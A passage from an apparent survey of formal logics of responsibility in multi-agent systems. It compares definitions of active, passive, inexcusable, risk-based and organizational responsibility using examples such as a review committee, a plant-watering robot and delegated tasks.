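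Redundancy in a team plan can make it much harder to calculate an agent's degree of responsibility when the plan fails. In causal models generally, deciding whether an act's degree of responsibility reaches a given value is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For team plans with a limited number of preconditions per task, deciding this for an agent is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy when each task depends on a single minimal set of earlier tasks, with no alternative way of establishing its preconditions. The failure then has only one cause, which contains all the missing intentions, and a program can find an agent's degree of responsibility by counting.

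A more basic limitation is that the method considers only the tasks the plan assigns. Alechina and colleagues assume that the agents have agreed to these assignments and can carry them out. An agent that could have rescued the plan by doing an extra task has a degree of responsibility of 0. If the plan was bad, for instance because it assigned a task to an agent that couldn't do it, the method may give that agent responsibility that belongs to the planner.

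### Four versions of the missed deadline

In the committee example, B's reviews never arrived and the chair made no decision. To apply the definitions to the missed deadline, we also need to know whether the chair could have decided using A's reviews alone, and whether the chair would have acted on B's reviews (waiting) or done nothing even with a full set (idling). The table lists the agents responsible for the missed deadline in each case, treating waiting and idling as different strategies. For simplicity, nobody in this version can send reminders or take over another agent's papers. The degrees use the later definition of a cause.

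| Were A's reviews enough? | The chair | Active | Passive | Contributive | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Waiting | B | B | B | B: 1 |
| No | Idle | B and chair | Nobody | B and chair | 1/2 each |
| Yes | Waiting | Nobody | B and chair | B and chair | 1 each |
| Yes | Idle | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair: 1 |

In the second row, B and the chair each guaranteed the failure, so neither could have prevented it alone. Like the men with the car, each has an excuse that depends on the other's failure. In the third row, the authors would have heard if B had sent its reviews or the chair had used A's, so either agent could have prevented the failure and neither guaranteed it. A system that sanctioned only active responsibility would punish both agents in the second row and neither in the third, while one that sanctioned only passive responsibility would do the reverse.

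The result in the last row depends on the definition of a cause. Chockler and Halpern's original definition would give B a degree of 1/2, because changing only one other fact, so that the chair is waiting for B's reviews instead of idle, would make those reviews decisive. It seems odd to hold B responsible for this reason, since the idle chair would have ignored B's reviews and could have met the deadline without them.

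The log is identical in all four rows, since a waiting chair and an idle one both do nothing. Parker and colleagues define a plan as a fixed sequence of actions, so their model cannot represent a chair that would have reacted to B's reviews. It would classify the first row like the second, as a case in which B could not have prevented the failure. This is a serious drawback for modelling organizations, where most agents act on what they receive from others.

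De Giacomo and colleagues instead use strategies, which can represent a chair that waits. They note that more than one strategy could have produced the events in a log. When only the log is available, they attribute passive responsibility to an agent if it could have prevented the outcome under at least one of these strategies. If we apply their definition to reviewer B and treat the other agents as its environment, B is passively responsible in every row, because the chair may have been waiting. If we allow reminders, the chair is also passively responsible, because B might have responded to one. This rule avoids excusing agents too easily, but it bases responsibility on reactions that might never have happened.

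Reviewer A does not appear in the table because it had no way to help. Suppose that, in the first row, A could have read B's papers and sent the missing reviews. B is then no longer actively responsible, since A could have made up for B's failure. Both A and B are passively and contributively responsible, and each has a degree of 1 if the model includes A's extra option. The method of Alechina and colleagues would still give A a degree of 0, because the plan never assigned B's papers to A.

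Holding A responsible seems unfair if it did everything the plan required and had no reason to think that B's papers were unread. Passive responsibility requires only that an agent could have prevented the outcome, whether or not it had reason to try. In a large organization, this could include dozens of agents that might have helped if they had happened to look. De Giacomo and colleagues themselves call passive responsibility a weak notion. Following Braham and van Hees, they propose strengthening it so that an agent is responsible only if it could reasonably have been expected to choose the alternative.

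## Knowledge, excuses and risk

Most people would want more than passive responsibility before blaming an agent such as reviewer A. They might ask whether the agent knew how to prevent the outcome and whether it had an excuse for its choice. They might also blame an agent for recklessly risking an outcome that, by luck, did not occur. Neither active nor passive responsibility covers this case, since both require the outcome to have occurred.

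### Knowing which action would help

Suppose a patient will die without a medicine that is locked in a safe. An agent has time to try only one three-digit code, enters a wrong one, and the patient dies. The agent is passively responsible, because the right code would have saved the patient. But it seems wrong to blame the agent if it had no way to find out the code. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe to distinguish knowing that some code opens it from knowing which code does.

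The standard solution is to require a uniform strategy, which selects the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Here the agent cannot tell apart 1,000 situations, one for each possible code. Each has an action that opens the safe, but no single action works in all of them, so the agent has no uniform strategy that guarantees success. If it had seen the code on a note, only one situation would remain, and it would have such a strategy.

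The difference is the order of two symbols. K means that the agent knows something, and [a]¬ω means that action a guarantees that outcome ω does not occur.

- K ∃a [a]¬ω: the agent knows that some action would prevent ω.
- ∃a K [a]¬ω: there is an action that the agent knows would prevent ω.

The first statement is true of the agent at the safe, but only the second is a good basis for blame, and it is false.

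Gladyshev and colleagues build this requirement into a general definition of group responsibility, which they trace to several earlier works. A coalition is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The outcome occurred.
2. The coalition had a joint strategy that would have prevented the outcome, and its members knew which strategy this was.
3. No smaller coalition within it meets the second condition.

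They interpret the second condition to mean that each member knew. They consider distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their information, too weak a requirement. So if one agent knows the first digit of the code and another knows the last two, the two agents do not count as knowing the code. They consider common knowledge, where everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, too demanding.

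One could object that these two agents only had to talk to each other. The logic of Gladyshev and colleagues can express this objection because its operators for time and knowledge can be nested. A designer can ask whether, two steps earlier, the coalition had an action that it knew would let it find out how to prevent the outcome. Telling each other the digits is such an action, and so is looking in the drawer where someone keeps the code. This version excuses agents for their ignorance only if they could not have found out what they needed to know. However, the designer must fix the number of steps in advance, since the logic cannot express "at some time in the past".

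The second condition also differs from passive responsibility in that the coalition's strategy must work whatever the outsiders do, whereas Parker and colleagues hold the other agents' actions fixed. This changes the results for the workshop committee. Suppose again that A's reviews have arrived and that nobody can send reminders or take over another agent's papers. If A's reviews were not enough for a decision, neither B nor the chair alone could have guaranteed that the authors would hear in time, but together they could have, so they are responsible as a pair. If A's reviews were enough and the chair knew this, the chair alone is responsible. If the chair did not know it, the pair is again responsible.

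These results depend on what the chair knew about A's reviews, but not on whether the chair was waiting or idle, which the log cannot show. They can be harsh, because a chair that would have decided as soon as B's reviews arrived shares responsibility with a reviewer that sent nothing. Under the definition, it is enough that B knew how to get the decisions out by 1 June, even if B had never heard of the norm.

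### Causing, knowing and intending

Criminal law distinguishes between causing a death, causing it knowingly and causing it on purpose. The logician Jan Broersen analysed such states of mind and derived three categories of responsibility, which *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) explains. Causal responsibility concerns who brought about the outcome, informational responsibility concerns whether that agent acted consciously, and motivational responsibility concerns whether it acted intentionally.

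*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives the example of a driver who hits and kills a traffic officer at a school crossing and is charged with first-degree murder. She clearly caused the death, but whether the charge is justified depends on what she knew and intended. The paper defines an active and a passive form of each category of responsibility, described in words in the following table.

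| Category | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The agent guaranteed the outcome and could have prevented it | The outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it |
| Informational | The agent knowingly guaranteed the outcome and could have knowingly prevented it | The outcome occurred, the agent knew it was not preventing it, and it could have knowingly prevented it |
| Motivational | The agent knowingly and intentionally guaranteed the outcome and could have knowingly prevented it | The outcome occurred, the agent knowingly and intentionally refrained from preventing it, and it could have knowingly prevented it |

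Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. In each category the active form also implies the passive form. The agent at the safe has only causal responsibility, in both forms. It is actively responsible because entering a wrong code guaranteed the death, and passively responsible because the right code would have prevented it. But it did not know that the code it entered would guarantee the death, or that the other would prevent it.

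The earlier paper treats knowledge and intention as independent, so an agent can intend an outcome without knowing that it will succeed. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use this independence to rank praise and blame. Suppose two doctors each cure a patient with a drug that always works. The first wants to cure the patient but doesn't know whether the drug will work. The second knows that it will, but prescribes it only for the fee. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen rank knowledge without intention above intention without knowledge, so the second doctor gets more praise, although many people would prefer the opposite order.

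The later paper avoids this comparison by making knowledge part of motivational responsibility, but this creates a difficulty for the active form. A marksman who shoots to kill from a distance at which he often misses does not knowingly guarantee the death, even if he hits his victim, so he has neither informational nor motivational responsibility in the active form. The passive form still applies, because he knew that firing did not guarantee the victim's survival, and he could have guaranteed it by not firing, provided nobody else threatened the victim. A system that used these categories to set sanctions would therefore need both forms.

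How much blame an agent deserves also depends on what it ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes an objective "ought", based on the best actions in the actual situation, from a subjective "ought", based on the best actions given what the agent can tell. Blame is greatest when an agent fails to do what it ought to do in both senses. It is lower when only the subjective "ought" applied, and lower still when only the objective one did. The agent at the safe objectively ought to have entered the right code, but it had no subjective obligation to do so, because in this logic agents have subjective obligations only if they can knowingly fulfil them.

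The requirement that the agent could have prevented the outcome causes a more serious problem. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that it leads to "leniency on blameworthy agents", and adopts it mainly because it simplifies the relation between the active and passive forms. Suppose two operators each control a valve, and opening either valve floods a village. The first operator knowingly opens hers, while the second leaves hers shut. The first operator guaranteed the flood, but she could not have guaranteed that the village stayed dry, because the second could have opened the other valve. She is therefore not responsible in any of the six ways listed in the table.

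The group definition also fails, because it makes the two operators jointly responsible although the second did nothing wrong. Parker and colleagues' definition of active responsibility gives the right answer here. It requires only that some joint plan would have avoided the flood, and leaving both valves shut would have done so.

### Acting without an excuse

An agent can make a bad choice even when it cannot guarantee a good outcome. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore compare the agent's strategy with its alternatives across every behaviour of the environment that the model allows. The environment is everything apart from the agent, including other agents.

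One strategy dominates another for avoiding an outcome if it avoids the outcome in every case where the other does. An agent has inexcusable passive responsibility for an outcome if:

1. the outcome occurred,
2. an alternative strategy would have avoided it, given how the environment actually behaved, and
3. this alternative dominates the strategy that the agent used.

A passively responsible agent can often reply that it did not know what the environment would do. This excuse fails if the alternative was at least as good whatever the environment did. The published version of the work, *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025), renames passive responsibility without this excuse "strong passive responsibility" and calls the ordinary kind "weak".

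The definition works well for the two valves. Opening a valve never keeps the village dry, so leaving it shut dominates opening it. Given what the second operator did, leaving the first valve shut would also have prevented the flood, so the first operator has no excuse.

### The robot and the plant

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that looks after a plant for one day. The robot can water the plant in the morning and again later in the day, and it may rain at either time. Suppose first that the plant dies unless it gets water at least once. The robot never waters it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. Watering in the morning would have kept the plant alive in any weather, so the robot is inexcusably responsible.

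The case is more complicated if the plant must get water exactly once and rain counts as water. The table shows how many times the plant gets water under four strategies, counting the robot's watering and the rain separately even when they coincide. The first three strategies come from De Giacomo and colleagues. In the fourth, which is added here, the robot waits and waters in the evening only if it did not rain in the morning.

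| Strategy | No rain | Rain in the morning only | Rain in the evening only | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water morning and evening | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Water only in the morning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Never water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait and see | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose it rains only in the evening. If the robot watered in the morning, the plant gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible, because the rain alone would have been enough. But it has an excuse, since never watering would have failed on a dry day. If the robot watered in both the morning and the evening, it has no excuse. That strategy fails in all weather, so never watering dominates it and would have succeeded on this day.

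The robot's excuse for watering in the morning is weaker than it looks, because waiting succeeds in every column where watering in the morning does, and also when it rains only in the morning. Waiting would therefore dominate watering in the morning if the weather did not depend on the robot's actions. De Giacomo and colleagues reach a different result because they let the environment depend on what the agent does. For example, their model includes the possibility that it rains twice if the robot leaves the plant dry in the morning, and not at all otherwise. In that case, watering in the morning succeeds and waiting fails, so waiting does not dominate.

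Real weather does not depend on what the robot does, but it would be hard to exclude weather that does from the model. A designer describes the possible environments with a rule about what can happen in a single run, and such a rule cannot easily express that the weather would have been the same if the robot had acted differently.

An environment that reacts is more realistic for an organization, but the designer must still restrict how it reacts. If the designer allows a chair that informs the authors only when B sends nothing, B has an excuse for not sending its review. If the designer assumes that the chair informs the authors in time whenever it has all the reviews, B has no excuse, because it could have ensured success by sending its review.

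Under the same assumption, however, reviewer A has no excuse either. A could have read B's papers as a precaution, which would have ensured that the chair had every review. This strategy is at least as good as any other for informing the authors, and the definition ignores the extra work A would have to do. So the stronger notion does not solve the problem of the helpful bystander. Excusing A would require taking each agent's duties into account.

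### Doing one's best

De Giacomo and colleagues connect these notions with strategy synthesis, a field that studies how a program can construct strategies automatically. Researchers there distinguish three kinds of successful strategy:

- A winning strategy achieves the goal whatever the environment does.
- A dominant strategy is at least as good as every alternative, so it achieves the goal wherever any strategy could.
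- A best-effort strategy is one that no alternative improves on. An alternative that did better against some environments would have to do worse against others.

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If the goal is to give the plant water exactly once, watering only in the morning and never watering are both best-effort but not dominant. If the goal were to keep the plant completely dry, never watering would be dominant, but it would not be winning because it might rain.

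The main theorem links the two fields by showing that, before acting, an agent risks passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding that outcome, and inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort. Dominant strategies rarely exist in this setting, so an agent often cannot rule out passive responsibility. But a best-effort strategy always exists, so an agent can always avoid the inexcusable kind. When dominant strategies do exist, they are the same as the best-effort strategies, so an agent that does its best avoids both kinds of responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that inexcusable passive responsibility is the most useful notion for an agent evaluating its own options. This is a good argument when the aim is to anticipate responsibility, since a standard that no strategy can meet gives an agent little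 guidance.

In a similar theorem for attribution after the event, they state that the agent is inexcusably responsible exactly when its strategy is not best-effort against the environments that fit the log. This appears to conflict with their definition. Suppose the robot waters in the morning and it rains in the evening. The robot's strategy fails in all weather that fits this log, while never watering sometimes succeeds, so under the theorem the robot has no excuse. Under the definition, which compares the strategies across all the weather that was possible at the start, it has one. The definition gives the better answer, because an excuse depends on what the agent could tell when it chose.

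Checking for an excuse can require a lot of computation. De Giacomo and colleagues describe outcomes and environments in LTLf, a logic for statements about finite sequences of events, such as "the plant eventually gets water". The table shows how hard it is to check which kind of responsibility an agent risks by following a strategy, depending on which part of the problem grows.

| What grows | Passive responsibility | Inexcusable passive responsibility |
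|---|---|---|
| The formula for the outcome | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The formula for the environment | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The agent's strategy | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

A program can solve a PSPACE problem using memory that grows only polynomially with the input size n, though it may need a very long time. For a 2EXPTIME problem, the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

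A program can show that a strategy is not dominant by finding one case where it fails and another strategy would have succeeded. To check that a strategy is best-effort, the program must work out, at each point the strategy can reach, whether the agent can still force success or, if not, whether success is still possible. This requires solving a game whose size may be doubly exponential in the size of the formulas.

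These are worst cases, and a single norm may need only a short formula. A long strategy also causes little difficulty. Constructing a strategy that avoids inexcusable responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is checking one. The results are theoretical and cover one agent facing an environment. De Giacomo and colleagues leave systems in which several agents reason this way to future work.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

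Dominance does not account for how likely each behaviour of the environment is. Gladyshev and colleagues give an example in which only the probabilities matter. A software agent advises on treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying without it. Treatment A reduces the risk to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%.

Suppose the agent chooses A and the patient dies. No treatment was certain to save the patient, so the agent had no strategy that it knew would prevent the death, and it is not responsible under the group definition. The agent would also be excused under dominance if the model allows for a patient who would survive A but not C. Yet choosing A over C made the patient's death far more likely.

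Gladyshev and colleagues also question whether the patient has to die before the agent can be responsible. They compare the case with offences such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it, which a person can commit without hurting anyone. They therefore drop the condition that the harm occurred and define responsibility by its probability. Writing Pr(ω) for the probability of the harm, they propose two definitions:

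- A coalition is responsible for not choosing the safest option if, for some value r, its choice made Pr(ω) at least r, and it knew a strategy that would have made Pr(ω) less than r.
- A coalition is responsible for raising the risk if its choice made Pr(ω) greater than it was before, and it knew a strategy that would not have done so.

Both definitions also require that no smaller coalition could have done the same. Under the first definition, the agent is responsible if it chooses A or B, whether the patient lives or dies.

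The second definition covers cases like a self-driving car on a motorway. The risk of an accident stays at 0.001% if the car maintains its speed, rises to 0.005% if it speeds up, and falls to zero if it stops at a parking lot. The table compares the two new definitions with the group definition, which requires that the harm occurred and that the agent knew a sure way to prevent it.

| Choice | Risk before and after | Group definition | Not the safest option | Raised the risk |
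|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% → 55% | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Treatment B | 60% → 30% | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Treatment C | 60% → 10% | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Maintain speed | 0.001% → 0.001% | Responsible if there is an accident | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Speed up | 0.001% → 0.005% | Responsible if there is an accident | Responsible | Responsible |
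| Stop | 0.001% → 0% | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Each of the new definitions fails in one of the examples. If cars must choose the safest option, every car that doesn't park is responsible for taking a risk. If agents only have to avoid raising the risk, a medical adviser can recommend the worst of three treatments without being responsible for anything, because even the worst is slightly better than none.

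The second definition also depends on when one starts measuring the risk. Suppose one program accelerates the car and then hands control to another, which maintains the higher speed. The second program has not raised the risk, although it could easily have reduced it. In an organization whose agents pass tasks to one another, an agent could therefore avoid responsibility for a danger it inherited from another agent.

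Gladyshev and colleagues mention a variant of the first definition that allows a small amount of extra risk. With a tolerance of 0.002 percentage points, the car may maintain its speed but not accelerate, and treatments A and B remain unacceptable. This matches most people's judgement in both examples. But the tolerance is arbitrary, and it doesn't address why stopping seems too much to ask, which is that a stopped car can't reach its destination. The variant treats speeding up to get a patient to hospital the same as speeding up for no reason.

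Earlier work by the same researchers offers another option, a fixed threshold. An agent is responsible if it leaves the risk above the threshold when it could have brought it down to that level. With a threshold of 0.001%, the car is responsible only if it speeds up, and with a threshold of 0.005%, it is not responsible for any of the three choices. Gladyshev and colleagues object that the law on endangerment usually specifies no such number. A threshold can also excuse very bad choices. If it were 5% in the medical example, no treatment would bring the risk down to that level, so the adviser would not be responsible even for choosing A.

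Gladyshev and colleagues regard the logic itself as their main contribution, because designers can use it to write down whichever definition suits their application. They don't claim that any one of the definitions above is right for every purpose. They prove that the logic has a complete set of axioms, which means that every formula true in all models has a proof. A program can check whether a formula is true in a given model, and the time this takes is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

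This is much faster than the doubly exponential methods for LTLf, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the model here lists every state explicitly, whereas a short LTLf formula can describe a very large number of them. The formula for a coalition's responsibility also has to rule out every smaller coalition within it. A coalition of 20 agents contains more than a million of these, so the formula becomes very long.

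Gladyshev and colleagues allow only a fixed, finite set of probabilities because the definitions compare the probability of the same event under different choices, and most logics of probability cannot express such comparisons. They point out that people often use such scales anyway, for example in leaflets that list a side effect as occurring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

The knowledge condition in these definitions is incomplete because it requires an agent to have known how to lower the risk, but not how high the risk of its own choice was. Suppose the medical adviser knows that C carries a 10% risk, and has good but misleading evidence that A carries only 5%. It chooses A because A seems safest. The true risk of A is 55%, so under these definitions the adviser is responsible for not choosing the safest option, although it tried to. Requiring that the agent also knew its choice was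 riskier than the alternative would excuse the adviser, but it would also excuse an agent that never checked the risks.

A system that penalized agents for the risks they took would treat two equally reckless drivers alike, even if only one had an accident. But a log of what happened would not be enough for its monitor, which would need to establish how probable the harm was under each option the agent had, and what the agent knew about those probabilities when it chose.

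## Tasks, delegation and accountability in an organization

If a chair assigns papers to reviewer B, but either B or reviewer A could have read them, passive responsibility treats the two reviewers alike. A definition that distinguishes them has to account for roles and tasks. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum (2007) offer several such definitions in a logic of organizations. They claim that the less organized a group is, the harder it is to say which members are responsible when something goes wrong.

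### Power, coordination and control

The logic describes an organization by its roles, the agents that fill them, and three relations between roles: power, coordination and control. Grossi, Dignum and colleagues had already argued in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems* that organizational structure has at least three dimensions. The idea draws on the sociologist Philip Selznick, who wrote in 1948 that delegation constantly requires formal mechanisms of coordination and control.

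Each relation makes one kind of act effective. In the table, agent i fills a role that has the relation to agent j's role.

| Relation | Act | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | i delegates a task to j | i knows that it ought to do the task | j ought to do the task |
| Coordination | i informs j of a fact | i knows that the fact will hold at the next moment | j knows the fact |
| Control | i monitors whether j does a task | i knows that j ought to do the task | i knows whether j did it and, if j did not, i ought to do it |

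Without the relation, the act has no such effect. For example, an author can tell reviewer B to write a review, but B acquires no obligation because authors have no power over reviewers. The last row includes a duty of recovery, which requires a supervisor that finds a task undone to do it.

The committee's four-step plan (assign, review, decide, inform the authors) omits most of this. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum call an almost identical example a "raw plan". It becomes a proper plan when someone adds the organizational work, such as telling the reviewers which papers are theirs and checking that they review them. The organization's structure must also fit the plan. If the plan requires the chair to monitor B but the chair's role has no control over reviewers, the chair may learn nothing by monitoring. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum regard this mismatch as a sign of faulty design.

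### Four notions of responsibility

The formulas need some notation. Let [i:α]φ mean that φ is certain to hold after agent i does α, whatever the other agents do at the same moment. Let −α mean refraining from α, K_i mean that agent i knows something, and V mean that there is a violation. An agent ought to do α if refraining from it is certain to bring a violation:

O(i:α) = [i:−α]V

The four notions, slightly simplified, are as follows.

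| Notion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility for φ | i did α, and beforehand [i:α]φ ∧ ¬[i:−α]φ | i's act guaranteed φ, and φ might not have occurred if i had refrained |
| Blameworthiness | i is causally responsible for V through α, and beforehand K_i([i:α]V ∧ ¬[i:−α]V) | i also knew that its act would bring an avoidable violation |
| Task-based responsibility for β | O(P), for some plan P that contains i:β | i has the task β in a plan that the agents ought to carry out |
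| Accountability | i is blameworthy for V through −β, and at the start i had task-based responsibility for β | i knowingly failed to do a task that the initial plan gave it |

For a single step, causal responsibility in this sense is the same as active responsibility. It also applies to omissions. If B ought to review a paper, then by definition not reviewing it guarantees a violation, so B is causally responsible for that violation unless one would have occurred anyway.

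Suppose the chair tells B about its papers and B sends nothing. B is then causally responsible, blameworthy and accountable for neglecting its task. B is not responsible for the authors' long wait, because causal responsibility extends back only one step and the deadline passed much later. Obligations in this logic apply only to actions, so a designer would have to translate the norm that authors must hear by 1 June into tasks for particular agents. *Prospective Responsibility for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a more flexible model, in which agents can be responsible for maintaining properties as well as completing tasks.

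The chair escapes responsibility in this case because the logic derives the duty to perform each step of a sequential plan from the completion of the steps before it. If B's reviews never arrive, the logic doesn't derive a duty for the chair to decide on the papers. This is reasonable if the chair needed B's reviews, but it also excuses a chair that could have used A's reviews alone.

### A reviewer that nobody told

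Suppose the chair forgets to tell B which papers to review. B still has task-based responsibility, because its role and the plan give it the task whether or not it knows. B becomes causally responsible for a violation by not reviewing the papers. But it did not know that it was breaking a norm, so it is neither blameworthy nor accountable.

Whether the chair is accountable depends on the plan. If the plan lists informing B as a task for the chair, the chair has broken a norm of its own. It cannot be excused for forgetting, because the logic assumes that agents always know about the delegating, informing and monitoring that their roles require. If the chair also knew that telling B would avoid a violation, it is accountable for not telling B, but not for the missing reviews. If the plan contains only the original four steps, the chair has broken no norm, and nobody is accountable.

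It seems wrong that leaving a line out of the plan should excuse the chair. A year earlier, Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, had derived the duty to inform from the structure of the organization instead. Under their rule, the chair is responsible for informing B if:

1. the chair's role has a coordination relation to B's role,
2. B cannot do its task without the information, and
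3. the chair is able to check the information.

This makes the chair responsible even under the four-step plan. The drawback is that every agent that meets the conditions has the same duty. If reviewer A could look up B's papers and had a coordination relation to B, A would also be responsible for telling B.

Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum prove that if an agent uses a coordination relation to inform agent B of B's obligation, and B then fails to fulfil it, B is blameworthy as well as causally responsible. This shows that coordination, together with the act of informing, is sufficient for blameworthiness, but not that a coordination structure is necessary, as they claim. An agent might learn of its duty in some other way, and in their logic the chair knows its organizational tasks without being informed of them. Coordination is better understood as a reliable way to remove the excuse of ignorance.

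### A review passed to a subordinate

Suppose instead that B knows about its task and delegates it to C, a sub-reviewer whose role is under the power of B's role, but C sends nothing.

Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum informally judge that in cases like this the subordinate is causally responsible for the failure, but the organization holds the delegating agent accountable because that agent originally had the task. The subordinate can reply, in their words, that "you were the one appointed to it".

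The formal theory supports part of this. One proposition shows that if agent B delegates a task to a subordinate C through a power relation and C omits it, C is causally responsible for a violation. Another shows that C may still not be accountable, since the initial plan may not have given it the task. C is blameworthy as well as causally responsible if it knew about its new obligation. Delegating the task creates the obligation but does not inform C of it, so B needs a coordination relation to C as well as power over it. B can delegate the task and inform C in the same step, because agents in this logic know what their own delegation will achieve.

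But the formal definition does not make B accountable for C's failure. An agent is accountable only if it is blameworthy, and blameworthy only if it is causally responsible. B did not guarantee that C would send nothing, either when it delegated the review or afterwards, because C could have done the work. So neither agent is accountable, since B did not cause the failure and the task was not originally C's. The sentence introducing the definition requires only that the agent caused the violation, and omits the condition about knowledge, but B would not be accountable under this weaker version either.

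B might instead be accountable for breaking its own duty, since delegation gives C an obligation without cancelling B's. However, the logic treats "B reviews the paper" and "C reviews the paper" as different events. Whatever C does also counts as done by any group that includes C, but not as done by B. So if B still has its duty after delegating, B breaks it even when C writes an excellent review.

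Even more strangely, the definitions, read literally, imply that B violates its obligation when it delegates the review, unless it also writes the review at that moment. This follows because an obligation to perform a single action applies to the next step, and B can delegate a task only when it knows that it ought to do that task. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum leave the timing of obligations to future work. Later deadlines would remove this consequence, but C's review would still not count as B's.

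The informal account needs B to be accountable when the review is missing and not otherwise. Royakkers and colleagues come closer to this with what they call social responsibility. An agent is socially responsible if it has task-based responsibility and the goal of its task has become impossible or harder to achieve. In symbols, with D_β for this setback to task β:

social responsibility of i for β = task-based responsibility of i for β ∧ D_β

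An agent's task-based responsibility here depends on the allocation of tasks to roles, and delegation doesn't change that allocation: "Task-based responsibility cannot be delegated." B is therefore socially responsible if C sends nothing, but not if C sends the review. B can be responsible even if its own act caused nothing.

However, this definition contains no excuses, so B would be socially responsible even if the chair had never told it about the papers. Royakkers and colleagues handle excuses with a separate notion, task-based blameworthiness, which requires that the agent has a task, knows that it has it and is able to do it. This notion is also incomplete, because it does not require anything to have gone wrong. A conscientious reviewer would be blameworthy from the moment it learned of its task. The two formulas combined give a sensible standard, under which B answers for the missing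 review if it had the task, knew this, could have done it, and the goal was not achieved.

Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, use a similar standard without the condition about knowledge. An agent is accountable if someone gave it a task and it did not fulfil the task although it could have. For example, a vehicle carrying goods is accountable if it misses a delivery deadline it could have met. On this definition, B is accountable for the missing review if it could have written the review itself. Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, in *Applying strategic reasoning for accountability ascription in multiagent teams*, apply the same idea to teams and also consider each member's degree of accountability.

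### A chair that watched and did nothing

Suppose B keeps the task, knows about it and sends nothing. This time the chair's role has control over the reviewers, and the chair monitors B. The chair sees that B has not reviewed the papers, but does not act.

B is accountable, as before. Under the proposition about control, if B is causally responsible for a violation because it omitted a task the chair was monitoring through a control relation, the chair acquires task-based responsibility for that task. The chair now ought to review the papers. When it fails to, it becomes causally responsible for a second violation, and it is blameworthy because it knew from monitoring what B had failed to do.

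The chair is still not accountable, because the initial plan gave the review to B. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum intend this consequence, and judge accountability by the original allocation of tasks because delegation and monitoring keep creating new tasks as the work proceeds. This is useful for recording who was in charge at the start, but it is too lenient as a basis for sanctions, since it excuses a supervisor that knew of a failure and had a duty to repair it. A system could instead sanction agents that are blameworthy. It would then sanction the chair in this case and C in the delegation case, but it would not sanction B for C's failure.

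Control can make a delegating agent accountable, however. Suppose B's role has both power and control over C's. B delegates the review to C, monitors C and sees that C has not written it. The duty of recovery then returns the task to B. If B does nothing, it knowingly omits a task that the initial plan had given it, which satisfies the formal definition of accountability. As expected, the definition therefore covers a delegating agent that checks its subordinate's work and ignores the result, but an agent that never checks can escape this responsibility.

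This would reward agents for not checking. The designer can partly prevent this by listing monitoring as a task in the initial plan, so that neglecting it is a violation for which the agent is accountable. Royakkers and colleagues propose a more general rule, under which an agent whose role controls another's is obliged to monitor the other agent whenever it knows that the other has an obligation. They suggest more tentatively that an agent that has delegated a task has a duty to check whether the recipient has done it. B could not then avoid responsibility by failing to check on C, although it might still check too late for anyone to write the review before 1 June.

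### Tasks that an agent cannot do

Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum assume that all agents have the capabilities they need for their tasks, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Delegating a task may require giving the recipient resources, such as electronic money, or formal authority, such as a suitable document. For example, sub-reviewer C might need an account on the workshop's website to submit a review.

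The assumption affects who is judged blameworthy. Suppose B delegates the review without giving C an account. If we apply the theory anyway, C appears to have chosen not to submit the review and is blameworthy if it knew about its obligation, while B's careless delegation doesn't count against B. The duty of recovery raises the same problem, because a chair that sees a reviewer fail may lack the expertise to review the paper itself.

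Other definitions include ability explicitly. Royakkers and colleagues require it for task-based blameworthiness. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require it for accountability, and note that the verdict depends on how the tasks were allocated, including whether the procedure considered how many tasks an agent can handle and how long each takes. If the chair assigns B fifty papers for one afternoon, the blame belongs with the allocation. The TasCore framework (Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2020) covers task allocation and responsibility for agents with imperfect information. Imperfect information is relevant to ability because an agent may be in the same position as the one at the locked safe.

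An ability condition can also wrongly excuse an agent that overloaded itself. If B accepts papers from several workshops at once, it may be unable to review them all by the deadline. A system could address this by checking whether B was able to do the task when B accepted it. The system would still excuse an agent that the chair had overloaded.

### The power to prevent a harm

Conte and Paolucci base responsibility on harms rather than plans. In their account, any agent with the power to prevent a social harm has primary responsibility for it, even if the agent did not cause it. A social harm is a loss that reduces an agent's or group's power to achieve its goals, even if the victim is unaware of it. For example, authors who hear back late about a paper might miss the chance to submit it elsewhere, which harms them even before they notice.

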